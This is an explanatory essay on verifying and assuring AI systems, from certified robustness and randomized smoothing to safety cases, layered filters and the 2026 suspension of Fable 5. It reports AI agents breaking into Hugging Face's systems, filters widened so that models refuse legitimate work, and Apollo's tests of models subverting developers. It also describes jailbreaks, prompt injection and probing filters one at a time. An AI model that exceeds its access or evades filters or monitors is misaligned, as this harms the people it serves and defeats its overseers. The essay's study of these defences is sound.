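Language models are still far too large for these methods to verify. Typical benchmark networks have a few million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, 2025). Memory alone is a serious obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to compute bounds for a network with a single, very wide hidden layer, whose weights take up only 4 gigabytes. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed, but it does little to help with the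 exponential number of cases.

### Training for provability

Developers can make verification easier by training the network for it. Where adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst change that an attack happens to find, certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss:

min over θ of E[ U(x, y) ], where U(x, y) ≥ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y).

The bound U usually comes from interval arithmetic. Training pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow, so a verifier has few undecided ReLUs to split. Training a network on interval bounds alone limits its accuracy because the bounds are so pessimistic, so newer methods minimise a mixture of the bound and the loss on inputs found by an attack.

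Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks that one contributor trained with such a mixture and describes as state of the art. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds per picture, that no allowed change alters the label.

| Data set and largest change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
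|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Guaranteeing robustness currently means giving up a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255, the standard certified network makes almost seven times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best adversarially trained model, and its proven accuracy is less than half of that model's measured robust accuracy. Some of the gap may exist because the adversarially trained model was also trained on extra synthetic pictures.

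At 2/255, the wide network may be more robust than the standard one, although the verifier could prove less about it. If every unanswered case were safe, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network.

Each of these certificates covers small changes to one known picture. Goodfellow and Papernot noted that nobody can list in advance all the pictures a classifier will receive. A developer could run the verifier on each new picture during deployment and have the system abstain when the verifier finds no certificate. If the attacker's change is within the certified distance, a certificate for the altered picture shows that the original would have received the same label, although that label can still be wrong.

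### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size, because it never looks inside them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Starting from any classifier f, they define a smoothed classifier g, which adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that f chooses most often. If f chooses the top class with a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

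R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the colour values. The proof has four steps:

1. An attacker who moves the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d.
2. Of all classifiers that choose the top class with probability p before the move, the one that suffers most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move.
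3. For that classifier, the probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).
4. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p), so the top class still wins.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If colour values range from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each. Shifting every colour value in a standard ImageNet picture by 4/255, as the usual robustness test allows, gives a distance of about 6.

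Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so a tester has to estimate it by sampling. This limits the certified distance even if f gives every noisy copy the same label. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, the certified distance is then about 1.9. A million copies with the same label would raise it only to about 2.2, and doubling the distance from 1.9 to 3.8 would take around 500 trillion.

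Greater confidence requires much less extra computation than greater distance. Reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion, with the same 100,000 copies, lowers the limit on certified distance only from 1.9 to about 1.8. Smoothing is therefore compatible with very high reliability inside a small region, but many pictures get no certificate, or one with the wrong label.

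More noise extends the certified distance but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a distance of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a distance of 3, they certified 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% at a distance of 0.5 by using a ready-made image model to remove the noise before classification. The other 29% lacked a correct certificate, even though changes of that size are far smaller than those in the usual attacks.

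### Nobody can write the specification

All these certificates require a specification that can be written as a few inequalities. For a chatbot, the specification would have to define harmful text, and nobody knows how to write that definition.

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show how much a text specification can leave out. In one task, a small network has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark uses a language model to turn each sentence and its generated rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, then draws the smallest box that contains those lists. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning verifier proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample may not match any real sentence, and a new rewording can fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover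 the language model that produces the numbers.

In 2018 Christiano suggested several ways around the missing specification, none of which he considered sufficient alone. One is to train a model of the overseer, the person or system that judges outputs, and use that model as the specification. It would not have to run in deployment, so it could be much slower and more careful than the model under test. Verifying the faster model against it would then make the faster model as reliable as the slow one. This helps only if the slow model is right about every input, so the original problem remains in a somewhat easier form.

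Amplification might help because it builds a stronger judge out of many copies of a weaker one, so a trusted model of the weak judge would yield a trusted model of the strong one. Developers would still need a first judge they could trust without amplification. Christiano thought limiting the questions to a narrow range might make that possible.

A VNN-COMP benchmark already uses a learned judge on a small scale. One network generates pictures of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network, the judge, estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the request. The winning verifier settled 20 of 21 cases, 12 of them with counterexamples. A proof would still hold if the picture were wrong, as long as the judge's estimate was close to the requested distance.

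Another proposal was to make the adversary's task easier, as relaxed adversarial training does. In the first example, interval arithmetic in effect lets an imaginary attacker set both ReLUs to 1 at once, which no real input can do. If this attacker cannot break the property, no real attacker can, and the larger set of attacks is much simpler to check than the real one. Christiano suggested extending the idea to catastrophes by letting the adversary choose impossible internal states and extending the catastrophe checker to judge those as well. It remains unclear how to decide whether a state that no text can produce is harmful.

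A reader of Christiano's post replied that most verification methods assume unlimited, fast access to the specification, while human judgement is slow and expensive. The reader expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training, and expected the ratio to grow in more complex environments. Christiano answered that verification might add little if the property is easy to satisfy and the model's main task is hard. The reader agreed that the number of queries is not always an obstacle.

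Certified training is a partial test of Christiano's condition. Developers choose the weights to make the proof easy, and checking the specification takes almost no computation. The method makes proofs feasible, but the loss of accuracy suggests that today's image classifiers cannot easily be made robust to small changes in their input. Avoiding catastrophic behaviour could be easier or harder, and no comparable measurements exist for it.

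### Guaranteed safe AI

A certificate about outputs does not show what those outputs will cause. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving statements about an AI system's effects on the world. The framework uses a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

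Proving that no bad input exists is realistic where engineers already have good equations for the system. In a power-grid benchmark at VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition, a network predicts how to run the generators, and formulas then compute how far its answer would violate the grid's physical limits. The winner settled 68 of 69 cases, finding counterexamples in 6 of them.

Critics doubt that the approach extends to the dangers that motivate it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to a model of the physical world, not to the world itself, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model adequately. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, on the stability of a small drone's controller, illustrates his first point. The winner settled all 80 cases, but the benchmark models the drone's motion with a neural network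 trained to approximate the physics, so the certificates do not cover any error in that approximation.

The criticism is much stronger for a chatbot than for a grid controller. A chatbot's world model would have to predict what millions of readers do with its answers, and nothing close to that exists. For a grid controller, the equations are well tested, and writing them down lets other engineers check the assumptions. The proposal therefore seems most useful for narrow systems, or for a general system that can act only through a narrow, well-understood interface.

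### Proofs about language models and the code around them

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates to small language models, at the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. It follows sets of inputs through the layers of a transformer, with one set for each token. Its certificates show that a finding about the model's internal workings on one input also holds for a bounded neighbourhood of that input. They do not show that the model's text is safe.

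*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, approximating a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton. This is a machine with a finite number of states and a numerical weight on each transition, and mathematicians have good methods for proving things about it. The researchers first rewrite the transformer as a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time. They then approximate that network with an automaton, using a table of the network's outputs on every input made by joining a beginning and an ending up to a set length.

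The table grows exponentially with that length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and pieces of at most two tokens, it would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this has prevented them from trying the method on real models.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are close to those of a given automaton. But closeness is a weak guarantee against rare failures. If the total difference between the two distributions is at most 0.01, the model could write harmful text in one answer out of 200 even if the automaton never does. Ruling out rates near one in a million would require a far smaller tolerance for this difference, and part of the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the tolerance.

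A more practical option is to prove something about the model's permissions instead of the model itself. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that gives every input a trust level based on its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels. A monitor written in ordinary code chooses the operation based on the most trusted input and allows an action only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough.

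Because there are only a few trust levels, Shkolnikov could prove, by checking each case, that no untrusted text can change the operation or authorise an action. The proof holds whatever the model does, even if its supplier trained it to cooperate with attackers. The proof assumes that the operator, the monitor and the software that carries out actions are sound.

The proof does not cover what the model writes. A web page cannot make the system send an email on its own authority, but it might still put a false sentence into an email that the user asked for. To defend against this, Shkolnikov used prompts that remove commands from untrusted text and label its source. In tests with Gemma 4 26B, an unmodified open model, the prompts raised the share of held-out attacks that the system resisted from 27% to 94%. Against adaptive attackers, the share was 87%.

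Proofs about ordinary code now take much less human effort. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years.

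This progress does not carry over to learned behaviour. A property such as "this program never reads outside its memory" is precise, and programmers usually have a reason for believing it, such as a line that checks the length of a list before reading from it. An AI system can find that reason in the code and turn it into a proof. A network's weights contain no stated reasons, and "harmful" has no definition precise enough to use in a proof. The property may also be false, in which case a developer has to retrain the network and hope that the next version is better, while a programmer could repair the faulty line. Making proofs easier to produce still helps with the code around a model, including monitors like Shkolnikov's and the software that passes text to a filter, where Anthropic found bugs that worked as jailbreaks.

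## Reliability standards and safety cases

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model never gives a forbidden answer, so anyone who releases one must rely on weaker evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable systems should at least be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release.

Developers also mostly judge for themselves whether their explanation is good enough. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Lawmakers increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). But the companies still decide which safeguards are sufficient against cyberattacks, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026)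 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to older safety-critical industries. Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon. A filter screens every question and answer, and a monitoring team looks for suspicious accounts. The safety case would argue, with evidence, that these safeguards make the chatbot acceptably safe to release.

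The claim has to be precise enough that evidence could refute it. Here, the company claims that fewer than 0.5 people, on average, will get complete weapon instructions from the chatbot over the next year.

The threat model covers people with ordinary accounts who cannot see the model's weights. The company expects at most 50 serious attackers during the year, each spending up to 40 hours, for a total of at most 2,000 hours.

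The company has three pieces of evidence:

- Paid red-teamers attacked the filter for 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak.
- Staff staged 100 attacks that got past the filter. The monitoring team noticed 90 of them and closed the account before the attacker had all the answers.
- Engineers checked the surrounding code and found no way for traffic to avoid the filter.

The argument links this evidence to the claim. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a jailbreak means, with 95% confidence, that attackers find at most one per 1,000 hours on average, or two in 2,000 hours. The monitoring team stops 90% of those attacks, so at most 0.2 would be expected to get through. If the team's true success rate were 84%, about the lowest consistent with stopping 90 out of 100, that number would rise to 0.32, still below 0.5.

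The weakest assumption is that every attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. If one expert finds a jailbreak and publishes it, all 50 attackers can use it. The monitoring team would then miss about five of them, ten times the number in the claim. More hours of red-teaming would not solve this problem. The company could instead promise to block any published jailbreak within a day, but it would then need evidence that it can find and fix jailbreaks that quickly.

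An average success rate is hard to use in a safety case because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. When Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers, about 440 of 10,000 jailbreak prompts (4.4%) still worked.

### How layers multiply

The example multiplied the filter's failures by the monitoring team's misses. Most safety cases for language models contain a step like this, because no single safeguard is good enough. For two filters A and B, the exact rule is

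P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

If two filters, A and B, each miss 1% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.01%. If B tends to miss the same requests as A, it misses more than 1% of the requests that A misses, so the combined miss rate is higher than 0.01%.

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Harmful requests that get past both |
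|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% |

The 50% row can arise without any unusual coincidence. Suppose that 2% of harmful requests are in an obscure language, that each filter catches a random half of these, and that both filters catch everything else. Each filter then misses 1% of all harmful requests. A quarter of the obscure requests get past both filters. That is 0.5% of all harmful requests, or 50 times the 0.01% expected if the filters failed independently.

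Attackers make this worse because they choose their requests. Once someone finds a way of writing that fools both filters, every request in that style gets through, and the 0.01% figure no longer measures the risk. Attackers may also be able to work on one filter at a time. Suppose one random variation in 1,000 gets past each filter. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs about a million tries. An attacker who can tell which filter blocked the request could get past one in about 1,000 tries, keep what worked, and get past the other in about 1,000 more. This assumes the two changes do not interfere with each other, but it shows why a developer should not reveal which filter blocked a request.

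Timm and colleagues argue for several failsafes by comparing AI safeguards to an aircraft that can land with one engine. The comparison is fair for accidental failures but fits deliberate attacks less well. Engineers take great care to stop a single cause, such as contaminated fuel, from disabling both engines, and normally nobody is searching for such a cause in flight. An attacker may search for a single input that defeats every AI safeguard. Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness than two similar filters. For example, a rule in ordinary code that stops a chatbot from sending email does not depend on whether a classifier labels the message correctly.

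### What existing standards ask for

Aviation regulators start by limiting what a learned component may do. In guidance from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts machine-learning applications into three levels: systems that assist a person, systems that work in a team with a person, and systems that act largely on their own. The guidance covers only the first two levels, and only models that have finished learning before approval, so an approved model cannot keep changing in service. Applicants must define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that their data represent those conditions.

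These limits make the safety argument easier. If a pilot or a conventional system can catch the model's mistakes in time, the model need not meet the billion-hour target alone. The developer of a public chatbot could also freeze the model, but could hardly list the conditions of use, because users can type anything.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which accompanies its leaderboard, is much less demanding. Under version 1.0, a model should withstand a set of popular jailbreak techniques and combinations of them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, other developers already use defences against all of these attacks. A model that fails is therefore less secure than existing methods could make it. A pass shows only that the model withstood a sample of known attacks.

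A standard can be useful even if failing it shows that a model is unreliable but passing it doesn't show that the model is reliable. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet the standard before buying them, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. However, developers could train their models on the published techniques, which would make a pass less informative. FAR.AI withheld some attacks, which should help reveal whether developers have done this.

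OpenAI has made safety cases part of its own procedures. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then tightened its rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring and isolated computing environments, because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment. It trains its frontier models without live internet access. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers must link every job in which a model works as an agent to an approved safety case.

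AI safety cases may fall well short of what the name suggests. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and not deployment.

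The guidelines list precautions such as reviewing the training data, containing the model, monitoring it live and recording dissent. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve a training run. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the list in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but thought that even all the precautions together would not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto.

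His doubt is reasonable, because a list of precautions does not by itself show that a system is safe. In the chatbot example, 3,000 hours of red-teaming supported the claim only after the company had estimated how many hours real attackers would spend. Even a long list can also miss a danger that nobody thought of.

Outside assessors at OpenAI are working on something closer to a full argument. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will test four claims, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

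1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims support one another. For example, the third means little without the fourth, because undetected attempts would leave the same record as no attempts. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

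### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government had to judge a jailbreak without an agreed standard. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work and had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the public version, which had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, outside and internal testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

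Anthropic had also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only slightly changes how a filter classifies requests then lets through those in the margin, but not the dangerous ones beyond it. With a larger margin, the model also refuses more legitimate work.

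Soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak and posted what he presented as forbidden answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a real one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help.

Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and they described it in a report. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On June 12, after learning of the report, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

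According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company found over the next two and a half weeks that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also gave the exploit task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, adding to the false positives already caused by a wide safety margin.

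The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's account includes no numerical threshold that the model had to meet. The known grounds for redeployment are the new classifier, tests by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Anthropic's promises of future cooperation. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The company promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds that, according to a reported letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic agreed to notify the government of malicious activity.

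Anthropic argued that the suspension applied a standard no company could meet. Every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic said recalling models because of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The record of attacks on other systems supports this. Competing models offered the same capability throughout the suspension, so removing Fable 5 can have done little to keep attackers from getting that capability.

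The first argument for the government is that the safeguards did fail. Anthropic had presented Fable 5 as a version that the public could safely use, but Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people bypassed the restriction within days. Anthropic called the behaviour routine defensive work on the border of what it meant to block. Yet in its later explanation of the filters, Anthropic lists exploit development among the things it expects Fable 5 to block, so at least the demonstration code seems to have been something it meant to block. A government that learns of a bypass three days after a launch also cannot know whether a worse one will follow.

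That could justify a short pause to investigate. A suspension of almost three weeks is harder to justify on the public evidence, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic and the government may have known more. The final decision also did not require eliminating jailbreaks. If the new classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and the attempts were independent, someone who tried the same technique 69 times would have an even chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

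The margin has since narrowed for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes an update that made the filters block far fewer harmless biology questions than at launch. Setting the margin is therefore a continuing choice about how much inconvenience to accept for a given reduction in risk.

### Grading failures by their consequences

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum later published a similar draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Both grade each jailbreak by what an attacker gains from it and by how easily people could find and use it, and neither requires that a model have no jailbreaks.

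| | Anthropic's scale | Frontier Model Forum's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain and its breadth | Capability gain and its scope |
| How soon it could cause harm | Ease of turning it into an attack; ease of finding it | Ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
| Scoring | Capability gain scores up to 4; the four scores are added | Each question scores 0 to 3; the scores are added |
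| Overall rating | Five levels, from none to critical | Low to critical |
| If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools | Lowest level, whatever the other answers | Left to ordinary policies and security ratings |

In Anthropic's version, each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if a jailbreak has no quick fix, but cannot lower it. The forum is taking comments on its draft until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it before then.

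A common scale would have helped in June. According to Anthropic's tests, the technique in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The scale puts a jailbreak with no capability gain at the lowest level, so a government that had accepted the scale would have had little reason to suspend the model. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the event, and a company has an interest in rules that make its own failure look minor. An outside body would have to do the scoring for others to have much confidence in the result.

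Both scales also measure capability gain relative to the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same behaviour today would score zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

Rating a jailbreak by what it newly gives attackers is sensible for judging each new jailbreak, but it can lower standards over time. If a company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a better-protected model with the same abilities gives attackers nothing new. That jailbreak's severity rating drops, although the total danger has risen. A severity scale therefore needs a separate minimum, such as FAR.AI's, that applies to every capable model.

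Governments and companies are still working out who would enforce such a minimum. In late June the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic then asked for a more predictable process. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. OpenAI also supports mandatory national requirements, and its leaders have proposed that companies be required to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

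### Failing rarely, visibly and recoverably

Developers cannot show that they have met a requirement never to fail, and such a requirement gives them no reason to prefer a small failure to a large one. Several of these standards set a weaker requirement. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, whose developer would have to ensure that consumers have "no easy ways" to get this help. That is much weaker than ensuring they have no way at all. Anthropic likewise tries to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive, and keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate successful ones.

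How quickly a developer notices a failure can matter more than how often failures occur. Suppose attackers find four universal jailbreaks a year in one system, and the developer blocks each within a day. That system is open to attack for at most four days a year. Attackers find only one a year in a second system, but its developer doesn't notice it for three months, so that system is open for about 90 days. The second system would still look four times as reliable by the usual measure, the number of jailbreaks found.

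Developers can only fix failures that someone reports or detects. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that current arrangements for reporting jailbreaks do not work. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

Recovery also depends on being able to stop the system. OpenAI's Control Room, a central service for its research computers, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If the service goes down, the computers reject all requests to run a model. Raj reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. But the 35 seconds begin only after a monitor has detected the problem, so an undetected failure can continue indefinitely.

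Planning for recovery does not help if the first failure does permanent damage. A company can close an attacker's account, but it cannot take back instructions that the attacker has already copied. The dangers that developers worry about most are often irreversible. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm as a condition for tracking a risk. A standard based on recovery is therefore weakest for the risks that led companies to write safety frameworks.

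The chance of recovering from a failure depends on how long it takes to cause harm. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which could take months. If the company notices the conversation in its records, it may be able to alert the authorities before anyone is hurt. An agent that breaks into a power company's network could do its damage within minutes. A filter with the same failure rate could therefore be acceptable in the first case but not in the second.

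Where there is no time to recover from a failure, developers can limit what it could lead to as well as make it less likely. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, OpenAI keeps models in training away from the live internet, and EASA's guidance excludes systems that act largely on their own. Engineers can check restrictions like these more easily than a model's behaviour on every possible input. But the restrictions make the system less useful, and someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking.
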